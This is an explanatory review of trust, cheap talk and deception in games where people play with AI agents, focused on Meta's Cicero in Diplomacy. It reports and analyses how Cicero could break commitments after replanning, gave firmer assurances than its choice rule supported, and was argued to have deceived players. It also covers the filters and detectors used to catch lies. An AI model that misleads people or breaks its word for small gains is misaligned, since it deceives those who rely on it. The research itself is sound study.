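# People and AI agents in strategic games: commitments, deception, conventions and trust

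## The games, the players and what trust means in them

In economics and computer science, a strategic game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Chess is a strategic game, and so is haggling over a used car. For decades AI researchers worked mostly on games like chess, Go and poker, where a machine has opponents to beat and nothing to discuss with them. More recently, many have turned to games in which players need one another and have to make agreements, interpret hints or work out who is lying. Some of these studies put people and AI agents in the same game, which makes a mixed population. They bear on the practical question of what happens when people depend on a machine that makes its own choices.

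Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games and shifting towards whatever scored well, often in self-play, with copies of themselves as the other players. Newer agents build on large language models, which learn from text and can write messages in ordinary English. Some of these also have a separate program for planning or inference.

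### Five games

Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests coincide. In a common-payoff game, the players' interests coincide fully because they share one score. In a zero-sum game, their interests are fully opposed because one side's gain is the other's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, and most problems with promises arise in these games.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest mixed-motive game. Two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, present it as a joint enterprise in which Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell:

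| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan gains a point by slacking whatever Roberto does (8 instead of 7 if he cooperates, 6 instead of 5 if he slacks), and the same is true for him. Two selfish players therefore get 6 each when they could have had 7. Experimenters often run the game over several rounds so that players can punish a partner who slacked earlier.

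In an alternating-offer negotiation, one party proposes a deal and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. They take turns until they agree or run out of time or rounds, and without a deal they often get nothing. Suppose a seller would take anything above 60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay anything up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, so their motives are mixed. Usually neither knows the other's limit, and both have a reason to misstate their own.

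Hanabi is a card game for two to five players with a single team score, which makes it a common-payoff game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one ascending stack per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight information tokens on a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs. Good players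 therefore also draw inferences from their partner's choice of hint. If a partner points to a single red card when other hints looked more useful, that card is probably playable now. Experienced groups settle on conventions for these signals, which work because everyone follows them, though other conventions would have worked as well. A human partner may not share the conventions that an agent learned in self-play.

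Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power such as France or Turkey. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. The board has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres, and the number it holds determines how many military units it can keep. A power that captures 18 centres wins outright; otherwise, the survivors may share a draw. In each round, the players first negotiate privately with whomever they like, then all submit their orders at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support, often from a neighbour's units, and that neighbour is free to order something else. Li and colleagues class Diplomacy as zero-sum, which is fair for the game as a whole because any centre one power gains is unavailable to the others.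 Any two players, though, have mixed motives. France and Germany can both grow at England's expense, and either can attack the other afterwards. Cicero, the agent Meta entered in the full game in 2022, had to win over human allies under these conditions.

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to an opposing side. In Werewolf, a few werewolves hide among villagers, who vote on whom to throw out. In Avalon, Good and Evil players compete over a series of quests. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-player version with four Good players and two Evil ones, in which only the Evil players know everyone's side. A leader proposes a party for each quest, everyone discusses it, and a majority must approve. The party members then vote in secret, and the quest fails if even one of them votes against it. Good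 wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed quests or five rejected parties in a row. Fuller versions add special characters, such as Merlin on the Good side and the Assassin on the Evil side in *InMind* (2025). Merlin knows who is Evil but must use that knowledge discreetly, because the Assassin can still win the game for Evil by naming him at the end.

The two teams play a zero-sum game against each other, while teammates share a common payoff. A Good player doesn't know whether the person speaking is a teammate or an opponent, but can sometimes work it out by logic. Suppose two of five players are Evil, and a quest with Alice and Bob fails, followed by one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain an Evil player, which accounts for both, so the fifth player, Eve, is Good. Rahimirad and colleagues found that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1,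 a language model built for step-by-step reasoning, missed this inference.

### Talk that costs nothing

In Hanabi, giving a hint uses up a token. In Diplomacy, a player can promise anything to anyone, and the promise does not affect how the orders are resolved. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like this, which use up no resources and bind nobody. A promise of support is a commitment in the sense that the speaker has stated what they will do, but the rules let them do the opposite.

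Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can matter even though it does not change the payoffs directly, because the listener may act on it and that action affects the payoffs. They offer two tests of whether a listener should believe a statement about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. Between two friends who want to eat together, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests. Susan's promise of high effort in the prisoner's dilemma fails both because she would like Roberto to work hard whatever she intends, and she gains by slacking even if he believes her.

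Economists disagree about cases that fall between these two. In one such case, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best to keep her word, since she gets 9 rather than 8. But she would want her partner to believe her even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 rather than 7. Robert Aumann concluded that her partner should disregard the announcement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of this argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

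How much talk can convey depends on the payoff class. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that no equilibrium of a zero-sum game has informative messages. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Informative talk becomes possible when interests partly align, which is why Diplomacy players negotiate. Two powers with a common enemy have reason to share true information while that enemy lasts. Farrell and Rabin remark, however, that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory implies they should.

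### Trust, trustworthiness and prediction

Trust means making oneself vulnerable to another player's choice in the expectation that they will not exploit it. Trustworthiness is that other player's tendency to honour the trust, whether or not anyone believes they will. People can easily distrust an honest stranger or trust a charming swindler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, but adds that ideally they go together.

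A small game illustrates the difference between trustworthiness, prediction and trust. A player has 10 units and may keep them or hand them all over. If she hands them over, the experimenter triples them to 30, and her partner then returns either 15 or nothing. If he returns 15 with probability *p*, she gets 15*p* on average by handing them over, which is more than the 10 she could keep only if *p* is above two thirds. She can expect 12 if *p* is 80 per cent, but only 7.5 if it is 50 per cent. The true value of *p* is his trustworthiness, her estimate of it is a prediction, and handing over the units in the hope of getting 15 back is trust.

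Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the original version in 1995. Players used real dollars and could send or return any part of what they held. According to EconPort's summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, both players started with $10 and stayed anonymous, so no one could build a reputation or take revenge. A purely selfish second player keeps everything, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and five sent the full $10. The average across all 32 was $5.16, and they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent, on average. Of the 28 second players who received more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

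People treat trust as more than a bet on what someone will do. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2003) asked players for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would give up a sure payoff. As Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe the stakes, a player could keep $10 or hand it over and get back either $15 or $8. Handing it over yields more money on average if the chance of getting $15 is above two in seven. The players demanded better odds when another person would decide the outcome than when a lottery with the same payoffs would. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found the same reluctance across six countries, including Brazil, Oman and the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Annette Baier had already distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that people who trust can be betrayed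 and not just disappointed.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) takes the position that AI systems lack intentions, so trust in them mainly concerns ability and reliability, not honesty or goodwill. That seems right for a navigation system but fits less well in a trust game, where a player who hands over 10 units needs to know whether a perfectly able partner will return any once those have become 30. In Hanabi, by contrast, a partner has nothing to gain by exploiting anyone, so a player who says she trusts an agent is mostly judging its competence and whether she can follow what it does.

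Researchers also differ on whether to measure trust as a feeling or an action. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves "trust" for the user's attitude and "reliance" for whether the user takes the AI's advice. People sometimes say they distrust a system but keep using its output, so a questionnaire and a transfer of money can indicate different levels of trust for the same person.

### Four ways to run a study

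What a study can reveal about trust in AI depends on who is playing and on what the people believe about their partners.

Some researchers put AI agents among people without telling them. Rahimirad and colleagues did this with 44 participants playing Avalon. In each game, three AI agents and one human made up the Good team, against two human Evil players. Teams with the researchers' own agent, GRAIL, won 67 per cent of 15 games, against 27 per cent for teams built on an OpenAI reasoning model, a gap that just missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.054). This design shows how people respond to an agent's behaviour when they have not been told it is an AI. It cannot show how they feel about AI, and people may still detect the agent. The researchers report that GRAIL's repetitive messages made it easy to spot.

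When people know they are playing with a machine, researchers can measure their trust in it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with two bots each, four games per bot, and rate them on teamwork, predictability and trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used money as well as questions. Participants could send an AI any part of 100 points. The amount they sent was tripled, and the AI decided how much to return. They knew that it aimed to maximise its own points. Because they chose before seeing any return, the amount reflects what they expected of the AI, not how it had treated them in the game. Without a matching group that plays with humans, neither kind of measure can show whether people would have trusted a person more.

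Experimenters can isolate the effect of believing that a partner is an AI by telling participants that a human partner is one. Suppose people give 6 units to a partner they know is human, and 4 to an equally generous human they believe is an AI. The partners behave the same way, so the 2-unit difference comes from the label. Such a drop in cooperation or generosity is called a machine penalty. This design requires deceiving participants, and it does not show how real AI agents behave.

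Many studies involve only AI agents, which makes them inexpensive and easy to repeat. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had small language models play 100 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas for each combination of model and setting, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Cooperation rates were mostly steadier from round to round with messages. Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human Diplomacy games, had language models write the next reply, and compared the models' tactics with those of the human players. Studies like these can measure whether an agent keeps its word to other agents, or how its style differs from a person's. They give no direct evidence about people's trust, because no person in them has anything at stake or forms any expectation of the agent.

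Results from AI-only games are also weak evidence of how bots will do with people. Siu and colleagues found mostly weak to moderate correlations, up to about 0.5, between statistics from these games and people's ratings of the same bots. Cross-play scores measure how well a bot does with partners it was not trained with, as a human stranger would be. For scores with unrelated bots, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.05 once the researchers left out a bot that moved at random, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In Avalon, GRAIL grew confident about who was Evil when language models played the Evil roles, but stayed less sure when people did. Rahimirad and colleagues attribute this difference to people being better at deception.

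## How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, was the first AI agent to reach human level in the full game of Diplomacy, including private negotiations. Its makers had already built agents for a version without negotiation. One of them had learned purely by self-play and was superhuman in two-player versions, but it did poorly among several humans because its moves did not fit what human allies expected. Language makes it even harder to meet human expectations, since agents that practise talking only to each other can develop a code that nobody else understands.

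*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose two main parts are a planning program that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages about them. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), breaks the process into four steps. Cicero first predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It then refines the predictions by planning, and settles on moves for itself and for the player it is about to write to. Next it generates several candidate messages about those moves, and finally it discards any that fail a series of checks.

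### Teaching a language model to write from a plan

The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and was first trained on internet text. The researchers then trained it on 40,408 games from webDiplomacy.net, which contained almost 13 million messages. It learned to predict what a human player would write next, given the board, the recent moves and the conversation. A model with only this training imitates the site's players, including their mistakes and lies. To control Cicero's messages, the researchers added another input called the intent, which is a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient.

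The data from human games included messages and moves but not the players' intentions. The moves that players went on to make were a poor substitute. Suppose France promises to support England's move into Belgium and then attacks England. If the training data paired that promise with the attack, the model would learn to write friendly promises when given a plan to attack. Players also change their plans later in a turn, so even an honest message may not match the final orders.

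The team therefore trained a second model to infer moves from a conversation, using only turns in which the players seemed to have told the truth. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a language model estimated how likely it was that some player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest estimates and called the rest "truthful".

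This second model labelled every message in the training games with an intent. For each message, it received the conversation only up to that point, plus invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. This made it predict moves as if the two had just reached an agreement. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, its predictions contained the right orders 97 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before they restricted the training to truthful turns and 77 per cent for the most basic version.

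The truthful subset affected only the labels. The model that wrote Cicero's messages still learned from the whole collection, including lies, but the lies were labelled with the moves the liars had said they would make. The model therefore learned to describe whatever plan it was given, so Cicero's honesty depended on which plan the rest of the system supplied during play.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect with one position in which Cicero plays England. The model generates a request for France's support when given a plan to land an army in Belgium with French help, and an offer of support when given a plan to help France take Belgium. Two expert players on the team rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They judged 93 per cent of messages consistent with the agent's plan when the model received intents, and 83 per cent when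 it received only the board and the conversation.

### Planning near human play

Cicero also needed to predict what the other players would do. It started from an imitation policy, written τ, which gives the probability that a human would choose each possible set of orders, given the board and the conversation. On its own, such a policy is easy to exploit. In one test position, it gave a 94 per cent chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the policy gave an 85 per cent chance of a convoy to Belgium. Brown and colleagues suspect that the model treated the thanks as evidence of an agreement because, in human games, such messages almost always follow a real one.

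The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by assuming that players want a good score but also tend to act as humans usually do. Each player is taken to maximise

*U* = *u*(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each set of orders, and *u* is the score it can expect if the others play as predicted. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/τ) over the orders the player might choose. It is zero when π and τ are the same and grows as they move apart. A larger λ penalizes departures from human habits more heavily.

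Suppose humans choose orders A 80 per cent of the time and orders B 20 per cent, but B is worth 0.02 more. With λ at 0.3, the formula gives B a probability of 21 per cent, almost the same as in the human data. With λ at 0.001, it predicts B almost every time. When predicting other players, Cicero used six values of λ across this range, scaled to how uncertain the position was, to allow for both opportunists and people who stick closely to what their conversations imply.

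The score estimates came from a network trained by self-play without messages, again with a penalty for straying from human moves. Because negotiations are private, Cicero made a separate prediction for each opponent, using only its conversation with that player. If it was plotting with Austria against France, its prediction for France did not assume that France knew of the plot.

Cicero relied on its planning, not a separate detector for lies, to judge whether another player would gain by departing from what the conversation suggested. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero puts the probability of an English retreat at 85 per cent and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero expects an attack and strikes first. If England agrees on condition that France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws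 the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would expose it too much.

### How much the conversation counted

Once it had predicted the others' moves, Cicero chose its own orders, *a*, by a simpler rule. It took the set with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003

The first term is the expected score. The second favours orders that a human in Cicero's seat would probably have chosen after the same conversations. Suppose Cicero's talks point strongly to one set of orders, but a surprise attack would score slightly better:

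| | Orders the talks point to | Surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, *u* | 0.200 | 0.215 |
| Imitation probability, τ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.003 × ln τ | −0.002 | −0.014 |
| Total | 0.198 | 0.201 |

Cicero attacks because the attack gains 0.015, while the penalty for choosing a move with a probability of 0.01 over one with a probability of 0.5 is 0.003 × ln 50, or about 0.012. The logarithm keeps the penalty low even for very unusual orders. For a move that a human would make once in 10,000 games, the penalty is only about 0.026 relative to a move with a probability of 0.5.

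According to Brown and colleagues, the maximum score in a game is 1.0 and the average is one seventh, or about 0.143, so 0.012 is about 8 per cent of an average player's score. In these games, a player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres it held. Suppose a game ends with the 34 centres split 8, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. If one of the players with five centres had taken another from the player with four, its score would have been 0.19 instead of 0.14. A move that raised the chance of gaining that extra centre by about 21 percentage points would be enough to make Cicero abandon what its conversations implied.

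According to the supplement, even this small λ made Cicero prefer orders consistent with the dialogue when several options had similar values, so the conversation worked roughly as a tie-breaker. τ measures what humans tend to do after such conversations, not whether a promise is kept, and some humans break their promises. Orders can also have a low τ simply because they are unusual. The rule doesn't mark any particular statement as a commitment or penalize breaking it.

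Cicero mostly used larger values of λ for the other players than for itself. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that dialogue therefore influenced Cicero's predictions of the other players' moves more than its choice of its own move. They wanted Cicero to be able to depart from the move a human would most likely make when that move was poor.

### Choosing and filtering messages

Cicero's own half of the intent behind a message was the set of orders it currently planned to play. The researchers chose this to maximise honesty and coordination, although they knew it could reveal a planned attack. For the recipient's half, Cicero chose the orders that were best for Cicero from those that the recipient might plausibly play and a human might plausibly propose. A request for support was therefore meant to be one the other player could reasonably accept.

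Intents also covered moves up to the next movement turn, but these later moves came from a model that imitated human conversations, not from the planner. Cicero's messages about the next season were therefore much less closely tied to its planning than its messages about the current one.

The language model did not always follow its intent, so Cicero checked each draft before sending it. An ensemble of 16 classifiers screened drafts for nonsense and rejected 53 per cent of them in the league games. Another filter dropped a draft if adding it to the conversation made Cicero's planned move noticeably less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, this filter caught 65 per cent of those that contradicted the plan, but also discarded 24 per cent of the others. Only 20 of the messages contradicted the plan, so the catch rate is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the filter missed a fair share of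 such messages.

A third filter compared messages by their strategic value. Cicero sampled eight messages and, for each one, predicted how the recipient would respond and what its own planned move would then be worth. If the highest and lowest values differed by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it dropped the three lowest-valued messages and chose at random among the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15 per cent of the time. Human experts compared kept and dropped messages, and when they had a preference, they chose the kept one 62 per cent of the time.

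Suppose Cicero, as Germany, plans to march into Burgundy. Telling France would match the plan, but France would then defend Burgundy, making the march less valuable. The value filter would tend to remove that message and leave a vaguer one or a question about something else. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. The value filter thus removes true statements that would harm the plan, while the other filter removes statements that contradict it.

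### What honesty covered

By design, a message was honest if it matched Cicero's plan for the current turn when Cicero wrote it. But Cicero recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it played the last plan it computed. For example, Cicero might tell France it will support an attack on Belgium, and plan to do so. If Germany then offers something better, Cicero might switch to holding Belgium against France. No rule required Cicero to keep its word or to tell France about the change. Cicero would have broken a commitment without lying, because the statement matched its plan when Cicero made it.

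In the league, Cicero's messages could also lag behind events. Players had five minutes to negotiate, and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate, so the team ran a separate machine for each conversation. Only a message from the player in that conversation could interrupt the machine, so a message to France might be slightly out of date if Germany had just written.

The developers were fairly open about these limits. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, they wrote that Cicero always fed its actual intended action into the dialogue model, but might withhold details from a player it planned to attack. They also said that it might change its plans after a discussion, and that it only ever "lied" by accident. Mike Lewis, another member of the team, made the stronger claim, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally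 backstab". This is defensible if backstabbing means saying one thing while planning another. But a player who relied on a promise and then lost a province might use the word more broadly, and *AI Deception* (2023) later argued that Cicero had deceived people despite the precautions.

Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, described a game in the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. A player was nervous about units near their border, and Cicero assured them "100%" that it was not planning to attack and gave its word. Brown says that it really was planning to go the other way. The assurance was therefore accurate, but it sounded firmer than Cicero's choice rule could support. People who give their word usually mean that they will resist some temptation to break it, whereas a modest improvement in expected score could be enough for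 Cicero to break its word.

Human experts also have reason to be honest because allies remember how they behaved. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its dialogue models also received only a few turns of conversation at a time. Cicero therefore could not calculate that accepting a worse position in 1903 to keep a promise would win it a loyal ally in 1906.

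The intents covered only moves, so they gave the model no facts to draw on when conversation turned to its personal life, earlier games or problems with the website, which often come up in human games. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", to reduce invented remarks about these topics.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each game had six human players alongside Cicero, and 82 different people took part overall. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

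Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. In the supplement's list of scores, it came fourth among 46 such players and second among the 19 who played at least five games. It came tenth among all 83 players, but six of the nine above it had played only once, so luck could explain much of their lead.

Exchanging messages seems to have helped Cicero coordinate with other players. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any messages that turn. Support moves between Cicero and another player matched the supported player's actual move 2.6 times per game with the final orders and 2.1 times with the earlier ones. The figure for human players was 3.5, so Cicero still coordinated less well than they did.

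It is less clear that honesty helped. Andrew Goff, a top Diplomacy player on the team, told Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero performed better when it did not lie. Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* likewise reports that early, more deceptive versions did poorly and that filters against lying improved them. These accounts come from people who watched the agent develop, but the published experiments do not confirm them. Against six bots that imitated humans, Cicero averaged 32.0 per cent with intents and filters and 35.5 per cent without them. Brown and colleagues think this result mainly reflects the bots, which responded to the number of messages but hardly at all to their content. The team did not run the comparison with people because they expected a version without intents to frustrate players and quickly be recognised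 as an AI.

The league score reflects tactical skill as well as diplomacy, and it does not show how often Cicero did what it had said it would. A 24-game follow-up, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), compared Cicero's commitments with its moves.

### Why the players were not told

The website informed its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. The researchers did not tell the league's players that there was an agent in their own game. They said they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected disclosure to spoil the comparison with human players. People talk to machines differently, and a player whom others single out for attack or help does not get a fair test. In the team's earlier experiments without dialogue, several players said they tried to identify the bot so they could attack it.

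Brown told No Priors that the team feared players would discover within a few games that Cicero was an AI, and that word would then spread through the small community and everyone would start testing each other. That did not happen. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game, but no message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI.

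The second reason is sound for measuring playing strength, but it means the league cannot show how far people would trust a player they knew to be an AI. The design tied Cicero's messages to its moves but left the players with a false belief about who was sending them. After the experiments ended, the researchers told all participants about the AI, gave them a way to contact the team, and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations with it.

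## Whether promises were kept in Diplomacy

Because Cicero could change its plan after sending a message, researchers had to compare what it told other players with the orders it finally submitted to find out how often it kept its word. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* makes this comparison for Cicero and for the people who played with it, using a formal definition of a broken commitment:

BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 otherwise

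Here *a* is an action that one player told another they would take, and *A* is the set of orders the first player submitted at the end of the turn. If Germany tells England that its fleet will move to Sweden but doesn't order that move, BC is 1. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment, so the same applies if England suggested the move and Germany said yes.

The definition does not take Germany's intentions into account. If Germany intended to attack Norway all along, the statement about Sweden was a lie. If it changed its mind and sent the fleet to Denmark without telling England, it broke a commitment without lying. The paper calls both cases deception because England acts on a false belief either way, though in the usual sense Germany deceives England only if it wants England to hold that belief. A player can also lie without committing to a particular move, for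 example by inventing a rumour about Turkey or agreeing to an alliance without meaning it, which leaves no stated move to compare with their orders.

### Twenty-four games with a disclosed AI

In this study, people and AI agents played 24 games together. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. People filled 69 seats in total and Cicero 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, with ten minutes per turn. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew beforehand that they would face an AI, but they did not know which countries it controlled.

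Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning. They then marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were AI. The researchers logged the planned moves on which Cicero based its messages. Cicero sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59 per cent of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centres than the human players in every country. The gap was widest in Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, and narrowest in Italy, where the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

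To find commitments in the messages, the researchers trained a parser, a program that turns an English sentence into a structured record of who intends to do what. They trained it on 8,878 hand-annotated passages from earlier human games; about half the passages contained nothing about moves. They then compared the moves it extracted with the orders each player submitted. By this count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other.

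These percentages are low partly because the denominator is all messages, including greetings and questions. A rate per commitment would be more informative, but the study does not report one. Counting per message also gives a lower rate to whoever sends more messages, and Cicero sent about 205 per seat, compared with 107 for people. In conversations between a person and Cicero, where both sides had the same number of relationships to manage, Cicero broke 53 commitments and people broke 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

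### Correcting the counts

The detector also makes many mistakes. Experts read 4,792 messages and decided which were lies. The detector had flagged 39 of the messages, and the experts judged 20 of those to be lies, a precision of 0.51. The experts found 28 lies in total, so the detector caught 20 out of 28, a recall of 0.71.

The simplest way to correct the rates is to assume that precision and recall are the same for every group of messages. About 27 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people would then be genuine. Dividing by the recall, 0.71, to allow for missed cases gives 38, or 0.55 per cent of messages. This lowers every rate by 28 per cent, so people still break commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero does to them.

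Precision, however, depends on how common broken commitments are. If a group never broke a commitment, every flag on its messages would be false. A more reasonable assumption is that every message without a broken commitment has the same chance of being flagged, which was 19 in 4,764 in the experts' sample, or 0.4 per cent. About 28 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people would then be false, but only 9 of the 35 on messages between people. On these figures, the human rate of broken commitments is about three times Cicero's.

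| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Reported rate | Corrected, same precision | Corrected, same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 0.42% | 0.25% |

Both corrections assume that the parser is equally accurate on Cicero's messages and people's messages. That may be wrong, since the parser sometimes extracts moves that nobody mentioned from short replies such as "Sure". If people write more such replies than Cicero does, their messages will produce more false alarms. But false alarms would account for the whole gap only if their rate in messages between people were about 1.2 per cent, three times the average.

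Another problem is that the experts were looking for lies, not broken commitments. When a player broke a commitment because of an honest change of plans, they counted the detector's flag as a false alarm. In one such case, a person playing England said they were holding London, marked the message as true and then moved the army to Edinburgh. The corrected figures are therefore closer to a rate of lies about moves, and the true rate of broken commitments may be higher. The detector also looks back only one message and ignores promises of alliance, so it misses betrayals that develop over a long conversation. Given these errors, the safest reading is that Cicero kept its word about specific moves at least as well as the people did.

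### Suspicion and actual lies

Cicero broke fewer commitments than the human players did, but they trusted its messages less than each other's. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, 45 per cent agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17 per cent agreed that AI players did.

People were also poor judges of each other's honesty. Senders marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted five of these. If the recipients had marked 7.1 per cent of messages as lies at random, they would have caught about three.

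The study does not show why Cicero aroused more suspicion. It had no comparison group that believed Cicero was human, so players may have been reacting to its style or to the thought that an AI was writing. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, blames the messages. He told the USC Information Sciences Institute, where he works, that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that what it says does not reflect what it is doing. The low rate of broken commitments is evidence against the second claim for explicit statements about the current turn's moves. The claim is more plausible for remarks about alliances, past events or later turns, which Cicero's planner controlled weakly or not at all.

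People also admitted to lying more to Cicero. The paper reports that 3.7 per cent of human messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6 per cent were lies to people, but it divides both counts by all 7,395 human messages. Since people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, this exaggerates the difference. With the right denominators, people lied in 273 of about 5,151 messages to Cicero, or 5.3 per cent, and in 45 of about 2,276 messages to other people, or 2.0 per cent. They were therefore 2.7 times as likely to lie to Cicero, not six times. (The two denominators add up to slightly more than 7,395, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

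The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges. The same people broke slightly fewer detected commitments to Cicero than to each other, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the detector does not cover lies about relationships, which people often tell. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, even experts recognised only three of the 75 that the senders had marked as lies, and they labelled 13 others as lies. A player's own mark, an expert's reading and a comparison with the orders evidently measure different things.

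The paper also concludes that people could reliably identify Cicero. It measures this with an F-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and first-time players reached 0.77. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the score treats Cicero as the target, a player who called every opponent an AI would have scored about 0.8. The rise during the game suggests players learned something, but the final score is weak evidence that they could tell Cicero from a person. In the survey, only 29 per cent agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

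### Whether the talk changed anything

The researchers recorded plans before each negotiation, so they could also measure persuasion. They count a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient's final orders include the suggested move and the recipient's original plan did not. About 8 per cent of messages from both people and Cicero contained a suggested move. People adopted 21.1 per cent of other people's suggestions but only 10.9 per cent of Cicero's. Cicero adopted 8.6 per cent of people's suggestions and 7.0 per cent of its own copies' suggestions. The detector was better at this task, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

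Acting on a suggestion often involves trust, since a player who moves an army on an ally's advice may leave a border undefended. People may have resisted Cicero's suggestions because they distrusted it or because they found the suggestions less useful. Some players who switched to a suggested move would have done so without the suggestion.
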